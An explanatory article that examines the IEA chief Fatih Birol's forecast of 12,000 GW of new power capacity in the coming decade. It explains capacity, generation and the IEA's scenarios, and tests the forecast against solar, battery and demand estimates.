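# The IEA chief's forecast of 12,000 GW of new power capacity in ten years

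## What Birol said and the terms needed to follow it

In November 2026 Fatih Birol, executive director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), said the world would add about 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of electricity generating capacity over the next ten years, after adding about 5,000 GW over the last ten. The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris that publishes energy data and long-term projections. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Birol attributed the increase to electric vehicles, data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and air conditioning. He said the world has left the age of coal, oil and gas and entered "the age of electricity".

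### The interview

Birol spoke to The Guardian at COP31, the United Nations climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, and the newspaper published the interview on 13 November. Other outlets then reported it in slightly different terms. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com, reports that the world added "about 5,000GW" of capacity in the past decade and is "expected to add around 12,000GW" in the next. *МЭА* (2026), from the Russian business daily Kommersant, quotes Birol directly, though in translation, as saying that the 12,000 GW comes from the most conservative estimates. The bdnews24.com passage on the two figures omits that qualification. Kommersant also reports him saying that people will go on using oil and gas but that electricity is becoming the dominant source of energy, which is a milder claim than saying the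 shift is complete.

The accounts are also unclear about what is growing. bdnews24.com first writes that electricity *generation* will grow more than twice as much as in the previous decade, but supports this with figures for *capacity*, which is a different quantity. A hasty reader of Kommersant's paraphrase could think that world capacity itself will more than double. Birol is clearer in the paper's direct quotation, where he says the increase will be more than twice the previous one (12,000 GW is 2.4 times 5,000 GW).

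Birol said more about vehicles than about the other causes. He said electric cars made up about 5% of car sales five years ago, and he expected them to reach a third in 2026. The IEA also puts the rise in electric car sales over the past nine months at 60%, a figure that bdnews24.com applies only to countries outside China but Kommersant gives without that restriction. Birol said people buy air conditioners because the climate is warming and they have more money. Kaya (2026), in *IEA Başkanı Fatih Birol*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reported that he had named the same three causes in early September, before the summit, and had added that the energy needs of data centres had come to rival the consumption of very large countries.

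Governments at COP31 were considering a proposal that electricity should supply 35% of the world's final energy by 2035. An IEA special report had already found that cost-effective technologies could lift the share to about that level, according to Das in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*. *Energy boss Birol urges governments to accelerate global electrification at COP31* (Euronews, 2026) describes Birol urging governments to electrify faster three days before the Guardian interview appeared. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief that the summit did not adopt the goal. Because Birol was arguing for electrification as well as describing a trend, there is reason to look for the calculation behind his number, though his advocacy does not make it wrong.

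### The IEA and its director

Governments founded the IEA after the oil crisis of 1973–74 (PBS News, *Iran war has permanently reshaped energy priorities, IEA report says*, 2026). Its original task was to help countries respond together to major disruptions in oil supply, mainly by releasing emergency stocks, according to JODI's *International Energy Agency (IEA)*. It is now also one of the main sources of energy statistics. The IEA is an autonomous body within the framework of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. A board of energy ministers or their senior representatives decides its programme and budget and appoints the executive director every four years; its operating budget for 2024 was €77.9 million, according to the IEA's *Structure*. According to Plumer's *U.S. Tells International Energy Agency to Drop Its Focus on Climate Change* (2026), energy companies and investors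 use its figures for long-term planning, and governments use them to make policy.

The United States is the largest of the agency's 32 member countries. In September 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it would either reform the IEA or leave it, according to a Reuters report carried by Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). That report puts the US share of the agency's funding at around a quarter, whereas Plumer puts it at around 14% of the budget. The figures may cover different things, since countries can also make voluntary contributions.

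Birol trained in power engineering and energy economics and worked for OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, before joining the IEA in 1995. According to his official agency biography, *Fatih Birol*, he rose from junior analyst to chief economist, oversaw the IEA's main annual report in that post, and has been executive director since 2015. Worland (2026), in *The Energy World Will Never Be the Same*, describes him as an adviser to presidents and energy ministers, and describes chief executives as closely following his view of the market. His forecasts therefore get more attention than the same figures would in a statistical annex.

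### Capacity and generation

Capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at one moment, usually measured in gigawatts (GW). Generation is the electricity they produce over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) for a country or the world. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW of capacity running at full power all year produces 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

Hardly any plant does run flat out all year. Take a solar park and a nuclear plant, each with a capacity of 1 GW. The solar park produces nothing at night, less in winter, and less under cloud. The nuclear plant runs day and night except when its operators refuel or repair it. Engineers express the difference as a capacity factor: actual output over a year divided by what the plant would make at full power all year. Suppose, for round numbers, that the factor is 20% for the solar park and 90% for the nuclear plant. Then

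- the solar park makes 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.20, or about 1.75 TWh a year;
- the nuclear plant makes 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.90, or about 7.9 TWh a year.

Both count as 1 GW of capacity, but it would take four and a half such solar parks to match the nuclear plant's yearly output. Actual capacity factors vary a lot by site and year, and a solar park in a desert has a higher one than a park in northern Europe.

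A grid also has to meet its peak demand, the highest power that users draw at any moment. If the peak falls after sunset, the solar park contributes nothing to it without storage. Grid planners therefore need to know how much of the capacity they can depend on at that hour, which they can't work out from a total in gigawatts.

If the plants built in the next decade have a lower average capacity factor than those built in the last, adding 2.4 times as much capacity will add less than 2.4 times as much electricity generation.

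New capacity can also be reported as gross additions, which count everything that opens, or net additions, which subtract whatever closes. A country that opens 10 GW of solar parks and shuts 4 GW of old coal plants has gross additions of 10 GW and net additions of 6 GW. It may still generate less electricity than before. With the solar parks at a capacity factor of 20% and the coal plants at an assumed 60%, the country gains about 17.5 TWh a year and loses about 21 TWh.

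Birol's reported statement does not specify whether he meant gross or net additions. The English wording, that the world "added" 5,000 GW, could mean either. In Kommersant's Russian version, world capacity grew by that amount, which suggests net additions, but a verb in a translation is weak evidence.

### Primary, final and useful energy

The claim about an age of electricity depends on comparing electricity with other energy, and the result varies with where the energy is measured. Primary energy is energy as taken from nature, such as crude oil or coal, or as counted at the power plant, before conversion losses. Final energy is what reaches users, such as petrol at the pump, gas in the pipe or electricity at the socket. Useful energy is the heat, motion, cooling or light that users get after losses in their own equipment.

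Suppose a petrol car turns a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion, and an electric car turns four-fifths of the energy it draws from the socket into motion (again, round numbers for illustration). To get 20 units of motion, the petrol driver buys 80 units of final energy and the electric driver buys 25. If the petrol driver switches to an electric car, useful energy stays the same and final energy falls by 55 units. Electricity's share of final energy therefore understates how much of the driving, heating and cooling it powers.

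The same effect appears in the IEA's global projections. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* summarises the 2025 edition of its annual outlook, in which world energy demand rises by 15% to 2035 under one set of assumptions and by 8% under another, although people's need for energy services is similar in both. Part of the gap arises because a more electrified world burns less fuel and so wastes less heat. More efficient appliances also account for some of it. According to Evans, the 2026 edition gives useful energy much more prominence than earlier ones.

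Electricity is still well short of half of final energy use. The IEA's 2025 figure was 21% of the world total, and the figure in the special report that Das describes is 23%. bdnews24.com reports that electricity meets "about a quarter" of energy needs and fossil fuels meet the remaining three-quarters. This split is oversimplified, because power stations burn coal and gas to generate much of the electricity, and some of the non-electric energy comes from wood and other biomass.

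### Scenarios and forecasts

The annual report that Birol once oversaw is the World Energy Outlook (WEO). The IEA published the 2026 edition, with its chapter *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026), on 19 November, six days after the interview. Its projections come as scenarios, and the main ones are these:

- The **Current Policies Scenario (CPS)** counts only policies already in law or in force.
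- The **Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS)** also counts policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. It does not take pledges on trust.
- The **Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)** starts from a goal, limiting global warming to 1.5C by 2100, and works back to what the energy system would have to do. In the 2026 edition warming first overshoots to 1.7C and stays above the goal for decades.

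The IEA calls the first two exploratory, because they project forward from present conditions, and the third normative, because it starts from a chosen outcome. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the agency's chief energy economist, Tim Gould, uses Japan's fuel-efficiency standard for cars to explain the difference between the CPS and the STEPS. The standard requires new cars to use around 4 litres per 100 km by 2030, and both scenarios assume that Japan meets it. After 2030, the CPS keeps the figure at about 4 litres, while the STEPS assumes that Japan continues to tighten the standard, to around 3 litres by 2050.

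The CPS also differs in assuming that obstacles such as weak grids and a shortage of finance slow the spread of new technology. In the 2025 edition, for example, the power sector's yearly solar additions in the CPS stay flat at about 540 GW until 2035. Gould warns against reading this scenario as "business as usual", since in a fast-growing industry business as usual would mean more growth. Carbon Brief is harsher, saying the CPS amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their announced plans.

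The choice of scenarios has become political. The IEA dropped the CPS in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. Gould says it returned because the pandemic and the energy crisis, which had made it hard to use, were over. *IEA*, Carbon Brief's article on the 2025 edition, says the revival followed pressure from the Trump administration. Both explanations may be true. Wright also wants the agency to drop the net-zero scenario, which he has called "ridiculous" (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*).

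Each IEA scenario describes what would happen to energy if a given set of policies and conditions held. The agency insists that none of them is a forecast. All the scenarios start from the same data and use the same assumptions about population and economic growth, but they differ in what governments do and how fast technical barriers fall. Governments can repeal policies, miss their targets or overshoot them, and having several scenarios lets readers compare the consequences. The agency is more confident about results that appear in every scenario, such as electricity demand growing much faster than total energy use.

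Birol stated his forecast without conditions. bdnews24.com reported that the world "was expected" to add around 12,000 GW, and Kommersant's quotation names no scenario either. If the number comes from a scenario, its conditions were left out somewhere between the model and the news reports. By "conservative", Birol may have meant the CPS, which the IEA describes as the cautious view of how fast new technology spreads, or he may only have meant that the true figure was likely to be higher.

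## Where the 5,000 GW and 12,000 GW figures come from

The published accounts of Birol's interview don't link either number to a table or scenario, so their exact sources are unknown. The IEA compiles data that would settle the matter. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025 Free Dataset* has electricity figures for each scenario, and an extended version lists power capacity additions and retirements. Bayesian Energy's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a web page that charts the free data, lists battery storage under installed capacity, so a total drawn from the IEA's tables would probably include batteries.

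By a rougher check against the agency's announcements about each year's construction, 5,000 GW is about right for the last decade. The 12,000 GW figure looks too high for the CPS in the 2025 World Energy Outlook, and it fits the STEPS only if battery construction keeps growing.

### The last ten years

Renewables account for most of the 5,000 GW. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* projects about 4,770 GW of new renewable capacity over 2026–2031, 57% more than the world added over 2020–2025. Dividing 4,770 by 1.57 gives about 3,040 GW for the earlier period.

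These ranges seem to include both their first and last years, so they are six years long, although press reports often call them five-year periods. Argus Media's *Global renewable power capacity to double by 2030* (2025) reports an earlier IEA forecast of 4,600 GW of growth by 2030, with yearly additions rising from 683 GW in 2024 to nearly 890 GW in 2030. Even at 890 GW a year, five years of construction would add only 4,450 GW, so the forecast must cover six.

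The evidence for the years before 2020 is thinner. McCarthy (2025) reported in *Chart*, an article for the news site Canary Media, that the 4,600 GW was nearly double the total for the previous period, which was more than double the total for the period before that. The earliest of these periods, 2013–2018, therefore added no more than about 1,200 GW, or 200 GW a year. At that rate, the four years from 2016 to 2019 would have added about 800 GW.

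Batteries add less. The IEA put new battery storage at more than 75 GW in 2024 and almost 110 GW in 2025. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the market grew by an average of 90% a year over the previous five years. Working backwards from 75 GW at that rate gives about 80 GW for all the years before 2024. Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures brings the total for the decade to about 265 GW.

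The sum for 2016–2025 is then:

- renewables, 2020–2025: about 3,040 GW
- renewables, 2016–2019: about 800 GW
- batteries: about 265 GW
- remainder needed to reach 5,000 GW: about 900 GW

The remaining 90 GW a year would have to come from coal, gas, oil and nuclear plants. That rate is believable. Gas plants have never added as much as 110 GW in a year, but China and India were also opening coal plants throughout the decade.

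The 900 GW is only a remainder, so we can't be sure from it whether Birol subtracted retirements. He more likely did, because 900 GW looks about right for the growth of the fossil and nuclear fleets after closures and rather low for all the fossil and nuclear capacity that opened. The total also depends on which ten years he counted. If his decade was 2017–2026, a year of heavy construction replaces a year of light construction, and the total rises by more than 500 GW.

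### The pace in 2024 and 2025

Construction sped up during the decade, so the average of 500 GW a year understates the recent pace. In 2024 the world added 683 GW of renewables and about 75 GW of batteries, or roughly 760 GW together. In 2025 it added 800 GW of renewables, according to the IEA, and batteries brought the total to about 910 GW. That total included 605 GW of solar (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026) and about 160 GW of wind (IEA, *Global Energy Review 2026*, 2026).

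Those totals leave out coal, gas and nuclear plants. If the capacity of those plants grew in 2025 by the 90 GW a year estimated for the decade, the world added around 1,000 GW of capacity of all kinds that year.

Birol's 12,000 GW averages 1,200 GW a year, which is 2.4 times the past decade's average but only about 20% more than the estimate for 2025. If the world repeated 2025 ten times, it would add 10,000 GW, twice as much as in the last decade. Most of the increase Birol described therefore comes from an acceleration that had happened before he spoke.

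Renewable additions grew by 16% in 2025 and battery additions by around 40%. Two more years of growth at those rates would take the yearly total past 1,200 GW in 2027. However, the IEA's 2025 renewables report, as described by TaiyangNews, forecasts that yearly solar additions will drop from almost 600 GW in 2025 to just over 500 GW in 2026. Industrial Info Resources also reports a dip in total renewable additions for 2026. According to pv magazine, 2025 was the 23rd record year in a row for renewables, so even a small fall would end that run. It would also mean that later years have to exceed 1,200 GW to bring the ten-year average up to that level.

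### The next ten years under the IEA's scenarios

The IEA's *Renewable electricity* equates 4,600 GW with all the power capacity now installed in China, the European Union and Japan. Birol's figure of 12,000 GW is 2.6 times as large.

The 2025 edition of the World Energy Outlook contains enough yearly rates to test it. In the CPS, solar adds a flat 540 GW a year, or 5,400 GW over a decade. TaiyangNews puts battery additions in the same scenario at about 135 GW a year, or 1,350 GW over the decade. The IEA says wind deployment stagnates along with solar in the CPS, so it is reasonable to hold wind, hydropower and the other renewables at their 2025 total of about 195 GW a year. Nuclear capacity grows by at least a third in every scenario, which adds about 140 GW to a fleet of a little over 400 GW.

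In the STEPS, solar additions average about 650 GW a year and total renewable capacity triples by 2035. Argus Media reported that renewable capacity would double by growing 4,600 GW, which implies that it was about 4,600 GW in 2024. Tripling would add 9,200 GW over eleven years, or roughly 8,400 GW over ten. Solar accounts for 6,500 GW of the ten-year total and other renewables for 1,900 GW. The table uses the CPS battery rate for both scenarios, which probably understates battery additions in the STEPS.

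| Capacity added (GW) | 2025 | Ten years, CPS | Ten years, STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 605 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| Wind, hydropower and other renewables | 195 | 1,950 | 1,900 |
| Batteries | 110 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Nuclear | – | 140 | 140 |
| Subtotal | 910 | 8,840 | 9,890 |
| Coal, gas and oil needed to reach 12,000 GW | – | 3,160 | 2,110 |

Reaching 12,000 GW would be difficult under either scenario. Under the CPS, fossil-fuel plants would have to add more than 300 GW a year, over three times the estimated average for fossil and nuclear plants together in the last decade and nearly three times the most gas capacity ever added in one year. Under the STEPS, they would have to add about 210 GW a year, still more than double the past average for fossil and nuclear plants.

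Batteries could close the gap. A rate of 135 GW a year is only about a quarter above what the world installed in 2025, when additions grew by 40%. If battery additions instead grew by 15% a year from their 2025 level (an illustrative assumption, not a published IEA projection), they would total about 2,600 GW over the decade. Reaching 12,000 GW would then require only about 900 GW of new coal, gas and oil capacity under the STEPS, close to the remainder for the last decade, but still more than 1,900 GW under the CPS.

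The STEPS with rapidly growing battery storage is therefore the best match. This match is inferred from yearly rates, however, and the 2026 edition could change it. Evans reports that its main scenarios changed little from the year before, but they start from newer data. If the CPS now holds solar at 2025's 605 GW a year instead of 540 GW, it adds about 650 GW more over the decade. With fast battery growth as well, the CPS would need about 1,300 GW from fossil-fuel plants to reach 12,000 GW. That would be a lot of net growth, but it is less surprising as a gross figure.

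The difference between net and gross could also become large for solar. TaiyangNews describes an IEA calculation in which owners replace old panels early with more efficient ones. This could raise panel sales in 2035 by up to 60% compared with the STEPS, without raising total installed capacity. A gross count that included those replacements would therefore grow much faster than installed capacity.

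In Kommersant's translation, Birol attributes the 12,000 GW to the most conservative estimates. The figure is cautious relative to recent growth, since it requires average annual additions only a fifth above the 2025 pace. But it is well above what the CPS, one of the agency's own 2025 scenarios, appears to contain, so it is doubtful that the figure represents the IEA's lowest scenario.

Including batteries also affects the comparison between decades. Batteries have a capacity in gigawatts because they can deliver power, but they only return electricity that other plants have generated. Without batteries, the last decade's total falls to about 4,700 GW. If batteries make up 2,600 GW of the next decade's total, the remaining 9,400 GW is twice the last decade's figure, compared with 2.4 times when batteries are included.

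### Which technologies and which countries

On the STEPS figures, solar would make up a little over half of the 12,000 GW. This is consistent with Evans's figures for energy output in the 2025 edition's STEPS, in which solar rises by 344% by 2035, wind by 178% and nuclear by 39%. A large share of the panels will be on roofs. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that large solar parks supply about 2,000 GW of the growth in solar capacity to 2031, and distributed systems, which include panels on homes and businesses as well as off-grid systems, about 1,500 GW.

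Wind is a distant second among the generating technologies. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* projects that world wind capacity will nearly double to over 2,000 GW by 2030, despite rising costs and slow permitting. It also projects that hydropower will make up 3% of new renewable capacity to 2030. If that share held for the decade, hydropower would add about 250 GW in the STEPS, leaving around 1,650 GW for wind and small amounts of biomass and geothermal.

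Nuclear power adds little to a total measured in gigawatts, although reactors run for far more hours than solar panels do. According to the IEA, more than 70 GW of reactors are under construction worldwide, one of the highest levels in 30 years. At the 2025 pace, the world installs that much solar capacity in about six weeks. Construction began on a little over 12 GW of reactors in 2025, and many reactors take so long to build that they won't be finished by 2035 if work starts late in the decade.

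For gas, Power Magazine's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces* reports nearly 270 GW of new capacity in emerging Asia by 2035, about 70% more than the region has now. Coal is harder to estimate. Power Magazine reports that coal will still be the largest source of electricity in developing economies in 2035, even though the plants will run for fewer hours. A country can thus keep or expand its coal capacity while burning less coal. Closures in richer countries reduce the net world figure. The roughly 900 GW that the STEPS leaves for fossil fuels is therefore mostly a guess about gas and Asian coal.

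The IEA expects China to account for 45–60% of the renewable capacity built worldwide over the next ten years, depending on the scenario. Applying that range to the STEPS estimate of 8,400 GW gives about 3,800 to 5,000 GW. At the upper end, China would add as much renewable capacity in the next decade as the whole world added from all sources in the last one. The percentage covers only renewables, so it doesn't give China's share of the full 12,000 GW.

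This concentration makes the forecast depend heavily on one government's policy. If China built 10% less than 4,400 GW, the middle of that range, the world total would fall by about 440 GW. The IEA expects the European Union to add roughly that much renewable capacity by the end of this decade, according to a summary by the Albania Energy Association (AEA). Solar would make up about 70% of the EU's additions, split roughly evenly between large parks and distributed systems.

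Emerging and developing economies, a group in which the IEA includes China, add an average of more than 600 GW of renewables a year in the STEPS, over 70% of the world rate. After changes in US federal policy, the 2025 edition's STEPS projects 30% less US renewable capacity in 2035 than the previous year's edition did. Africa's solar capacity is projected to grow sixfold by 2035 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Africa Solar Capacity to Grow Sixfold by 2035*), though from a small base.

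Location also helps explain why solar leads in both scenarios, since solar panels are better value in sunnier places. The IEA finds that regions with strong sunlight will account for 80% of growth in energy consumption by 2035. In the past decade, regions with medium or weak sunlight accounted for half of the growth.

### Why construction could speed up

The main reason is falling prices. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that since 2010 the cost of solar power and batteries has fallen by about 90%, and that of wind power by about 70%. The IEA puts yearly spending on electricity generation at $1 trillion, almost 70% more than in 2015. Over roughly the same period, yearly renewable additions rose about fourfold, from some 200 GW to 800 GW. A dollar clearly buys far more capacity than it did, though the comparison is loose because the spending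 figure also covers fossil and nuclear plants.

Factories mass-produce solar panels and battery cells as small, standard products. A developer builds a solar park by repeating the same simple work across a field, and can sell power from one part before finishing the rest. A large nuclear or hydroelectric plant, by contrast, is a single project with lengthy civil works. The IEA attributes solar's acceleration to low module prices, relatively quick permits and broad public acceptance.

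Chinese manufacturers pushed prices down by building more factories than the market could use. According to the IEA, the world's factories could have produced more than twice as many solar modules as customers installed in 2024, and almost three times as many battery cells. Much of this capacity is in China. With so much idle equipment, producers cut prices to compete, which benefits buyers in other countries. Solar installations in 2024 were around 540 GW on the IEA's power-sector measure, so the factories could already make more than 1,000 GW of modules a year, compared with the about 650 GW required in the STEPS.

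A shortage of panels is therefore unlikely to keep the world from reaching 12,000 GW. But the surplus carries risks, and the IEA points to falling profits at some manufacturers and trade barriers in countries that don't want to depend on China. If weaker producers close, or if governments shut out the cheapest panels, prices could stop falling or rise. Chinese companies have responded in part by investing in factories abroad, including in Indonesia, Morocco, Hungary and Brazil. Even with cheap equipment, a finished solar park still needs a grid connection.

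### Other capacity forecasts

Besides its long-term scenarios, the IEA publishes a renewables forecast that looks about five years ahead. The newest edition, *Renewables 2026*, appeared in early November, about a week before Birol's interview. It forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity over 2026–2031, which Touriño Jacobo says is three-quarters of all renewable growth. That share is consistent with the total of about 4,770 GW that Industrial Info Resources reported.

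The forecast averages 795 GW of renewables a year over six years, including 600 GW of solar. Both figures are almost exactly what the world added in 2025. The agency therefore expects additions to dip and then recover, averaging no more than they did in 2025. McCarthy found that renewable additions roughly doubled from one period to the next, so growth of 57% would be a clear slowdown.

Reaching 12,000 GW at an even pace would require adding 7,200 GW by the end of 2031. If renewables supply 4,770 GW of that, other sources would have to supply about 2,430 GW, or 405 GW a year. In 2025, batteries, fossil-fuel plants and nuclear plants together added perhaps 200 GW. Even if battery additions grew by 15% a year and fossil-fuel and nuclear additions stayed at 90 GW a year, the world would add only about 6,400 GW by the end of 2031. It would then have to add nearly 1,400 GW a year from 2032 to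 2035, including about 940 GW of renewables. Birol's figure is therefore compatible with the agency's shorter forecast only if construction rises well above today's level in the early 2030s, the hardest years to predict.

The agency also revises these forecasts. In the 2025 edition, it cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, mainly because of policy, regulatory and market changes in the United States and China, Argus Media reported. A cut of that size is about 2% of 12,000 GW, so the forecast would still roughly hold after one such revision, but not after a series of them.

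Nearly all these numbers come from the IEA, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. A goal from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), a separate intergovernmental body, provides an outside comparison, though it is not a forecast. IRENA's *World energy transitions outlook 2024* calls for more than 11,000 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, three times the level when this decade's climate pledges on renewables began. Reaching that from about 5,400 GW at the end of 2025 would require adding about 1,120 GW of renewables a year. The IEA's 2025 forecast implied only about 9,200 GW by 2030. Birol's 1,200 GW a year includes batteries and fossil-fuel plants, so its renewable portion also falls well short of the pace needed to meet IRENA's goal.

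## How much electricity 12,000 GW would produce

If the 12,000 GW follows the STEPS with fast battery growth, the new plants could generate about 16,000 TWh a year. That is only about 1.6 times what the 5,000 GW added in the last decade can generate, even though the capacity is 2.4 times as large. World demand will probably grow by less, between 10,000 and 12,000 TWh, so the new plants could also replace some of the electricity that coal and gas plants generate today.

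### Output by technology

The formula is

generation (TWh a year) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × capacity factor.

Recent data imply a capacity factor of about 12% for solar. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that solar panels generated 600 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Panels installed at a steady pace through a year run for half of that year on average, so the increase came from about half of the 540 GW installed in 2024 and half of the 605 GW installed in 2025, or some 570 GW. At full power all year, 570 GW would generate about 5,000 TWh, and 600 TWh is about 12% of that.

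The world figure is this low partly because many panels are on badly angled roofs or in cloudy regions, and grid operators rejected some output they did not need.

The other capacity factors in the table are round numbers, chosen to be close to recent world averages.

| Technology | Capacity added (GW) | Capacity factor | Generation (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6,500 | 12% | 6,800 |
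| Wind and smaller renewables | 1,650 | 27% | 3,900 |
| Hydropower | 250 | 40% | 900 |
| Nuclear | 140 | 80% | 1,000 |
| Coal, gas and oil | 860 | 45% | 3,400 |
| Batteries | 2,600 | – | 0 |
| Total | 12,000 | 15% | 16,000 |

Solar makes up 54% of the capacity and 43% of the electricity. Nuclear makes up about 1% of the capacity and 6% of the electricity.

Each percentage point on the solar factor adds about 570 TWh a year. If developers build more of the new panels in sunny countries, as the IEA expects, and the factor reaches 15%, the total rises by 1,700 TWh. The fossil-fuel factor is the least certain, because companies increasingly build gas plants to run in the evening or in windless weeks. If the new fossil plants ran at 30% instead of 45%, the total would fall by about 1,100 TWh.

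The renewable part of the estimate looks reasonable compared with the agency's shorter-term forecast. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable generation will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, including over 600 TWh from solar. The table implies an average rise of about 1,160 TWh a year over the full decade, including 680 TWh from solar.

### How fast demand is growing

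The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) gives the latest world total, 28,600 TWh consumed in 2025, and forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts average growth of 3.6% a year to 2030, compared with 2.8% a year over the past decade. World demand would rise by about 1,100 TWh a year, up from 700 TWh. The forecast to 2030 starts from a slightly lower estimate for 2025, 28,200 TWh.

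If demand grew by 3.6% a year for ten years, it would reach 28,600 × 1.036¹⁰, or about 40,700 TWh, in 2035, an increase of 12,100 TWh. Running at full power all year, 12,000 GW would produce 105,120 TWh. The new capacity could therefore cover the whole increase at an average capacity factor of 11.5%, slightly below even the figure for solar.

Demand grows more slowly in the 2025 edition of the agency's long-term scenarios. Power Magazine quotes Laura Cozzi, an IEA director, as saying that demand grows by 10,000 TWh to 2035 and that the figure is almost the same in the STEPS and the CPS. From a starting point of 28,600 TWh, that is 3.0% a year. If demand grew by 3.6% a year until 2030, growth would have to slow to about 2.5% a year afterwards to reach the same level in 2035. An increase of 10,000 TWh lowers the break-even capacity factor to 9.5%.

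Creamer Media's *Age of electricity is here* (2025) puts the increase in demand at around 40% in both scenarios and more than 50% in the net-zero scenario.

Even the lower figure requires demand to grow faster than the past decade's 700 TWh a year. The five-year forecast also has electricity use growing faster than the world economy. According to the IEA, that happened in 2024 for the first time in three decades outside periods of crisis, but in 2025 electricity use grew slightly more slowly than the economy. High gas prices have already forced Bangladesh and Pakistan to restrict consumption, and a wider economic slowdown would weaken demand in larger countries too.

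About four-fifths of the growth to 2030 is in emerging and developing economies. China alone accounts for close to half, adding about 520 TWh a year. Its growth rate is slowing, from 6.5% a year over the past decade to 4.9%, but the yearly increase in terawatt-hours is still rising because its consumption is now so large. Advanced economies contribute almost a fifth of world growth, up from about a twentieth over the past decade.

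### The same calculation for the last decade

From 2015 to 2025, the world added 5,000 GW of power capacity and electricity demand grew by about 7,000 TWh. Meeting that growth from the new capacity alone would have required an average capacity factor of 16%, compared with 9.5–11.5% for the 12,000 GW forecast for the next decade.

Estimating how much the 5,000 GW can generate also requires an assumption about solar's share of renewables. If solar made up two-thirds of the 3,840 GW of renewables, and the same capacity factors apply, it would generate about 2,700 TWh a year and other renewables about 3,250 TWh. The remaining 900 GW of fossil and nuclear plants, at an average capacity factor of 50%, would generate about 3,950 TWh.

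| | 2016–2025 | 2026–2035 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added (GW) | 5,000 | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| What it could generate (TWh a year) | 9,900 | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| Average capacity factor | 23% | 15% | – |
| Growth in demand (TWh a year) | 7,000 | 10,000–12,100 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Factor needed to match demand growth | 16% | 9.5–11.5% | – |

The average capacity factor falls by a third because solar and batteries make up about three-quarters of the new capacity in the next decade, compared with a little over half in the past decade. Fossil and nuclear plants, which run for more hours, add about the same capacity in both decades, so their share of new capacity drops from 18% to 8%.

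Single years fit this pattern only loosely because hot weather and industrial output also affect demand. In 2024, demand grew by 4.4%, or about 1,170 TWh, and the world added roughly 850 GW, which gives a matching factor of 16%. In 2025, demand grew by 3%, or about 830 TWh, and the world added roughly 1,000 GW, so the factor fell to 9.5%. That is already the ratio the 12,000 GW forecast implies, though it was partly due to mild weather and weak manufacturing.

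### What fills the gap

If demand grows by 3.6% a year, the new capacity would need to produce an average of 11.5% of its maximum output to meet that growth. The mix of new plants would average 15%. The difference has several causes.

Batteries make up 2,600 GW of the total but generate no electricity. The remaining 9,400 GW would have to run at an average of 14.7% of capacity to cover the growth in demand, and this mix of plants would average 19.4%.

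Batteries also return less electricity than they take in. If each of those gigawatts took in three hours' worth of power a day and lost 12% of it, the yearly loss would be about 340 TWh. That is more than the growth the IEA expects in the European Union's electricity demand by 2030.

The demand figures measure what users consume, so power plants have to generate more than that to cover losses on the grid. Assuming a loss of 8%, another round number, a 12,100 TWh increase in consumption requires about 13,200 TWh of generation, and a 10,000 TWh increase requires about 10,900 TWh. The new plants could generate 16,000 TWh, so the surplus is about 2,800 TWh in the first case and 5,100 TWh in the second.

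Most of that surplus would displace electricity from existing coal and gas plants. Power Magazine reports that in the STEPS the fossil-fuel share of generation falls from about 60% in 2024 to below 40% in 2035. Based on the totals above, fossil generation would fall by at least 1,300 TWh, from about 18,100 TWh to less than 16,800 TWh. Since new fossil plants would add about 3,400 TWh, output from the older ones would have to fall by at least 4,700 TWh, or around a quarter. That accounts for nearly all of the 5,100 TWh surplus. The close match is partly luck, because the figures come from separate rounded estimates, but it suggests that 12,000 GW is compatible with the demand growth in the STEPS.

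How the older plants lose that output depends on whether Birol's 12,000 GW is a gross or net figure. If it is gross, some of them close. If it is net, closures have already been subtracted, and the surviving plants run for fewer hours. A coal plant that runs less can still cover its costs if the grid operator pays it to be available at the evening peak.

This displacement has started, but it will probably be small until about 2030. According to the IEA, generation from renewables and nuclear grew by more than total electricity demand in 2025, and coal-fired generation declined. But in its five-year forecast, the agency expects gas generation to grow by 2.6% a year and coal generation to decline only slightly. It expects renewables and nuclear to supply around half of all electricity in 2030. Because total generation is growing, fossil fuels would still generate about as much electricity then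 as they do today. Most of the fall in fossil generation in the STEPS must therefore come between 2030 and 2035.

If demand grew faster, by 3.6% a year for the whole decade, the surplus would be 2,800 TWh, less than the 3,400 TWh that new fossil plants would add. Total coal and gas generation would then rise slightly, even with 12,000 GW of new capacity.

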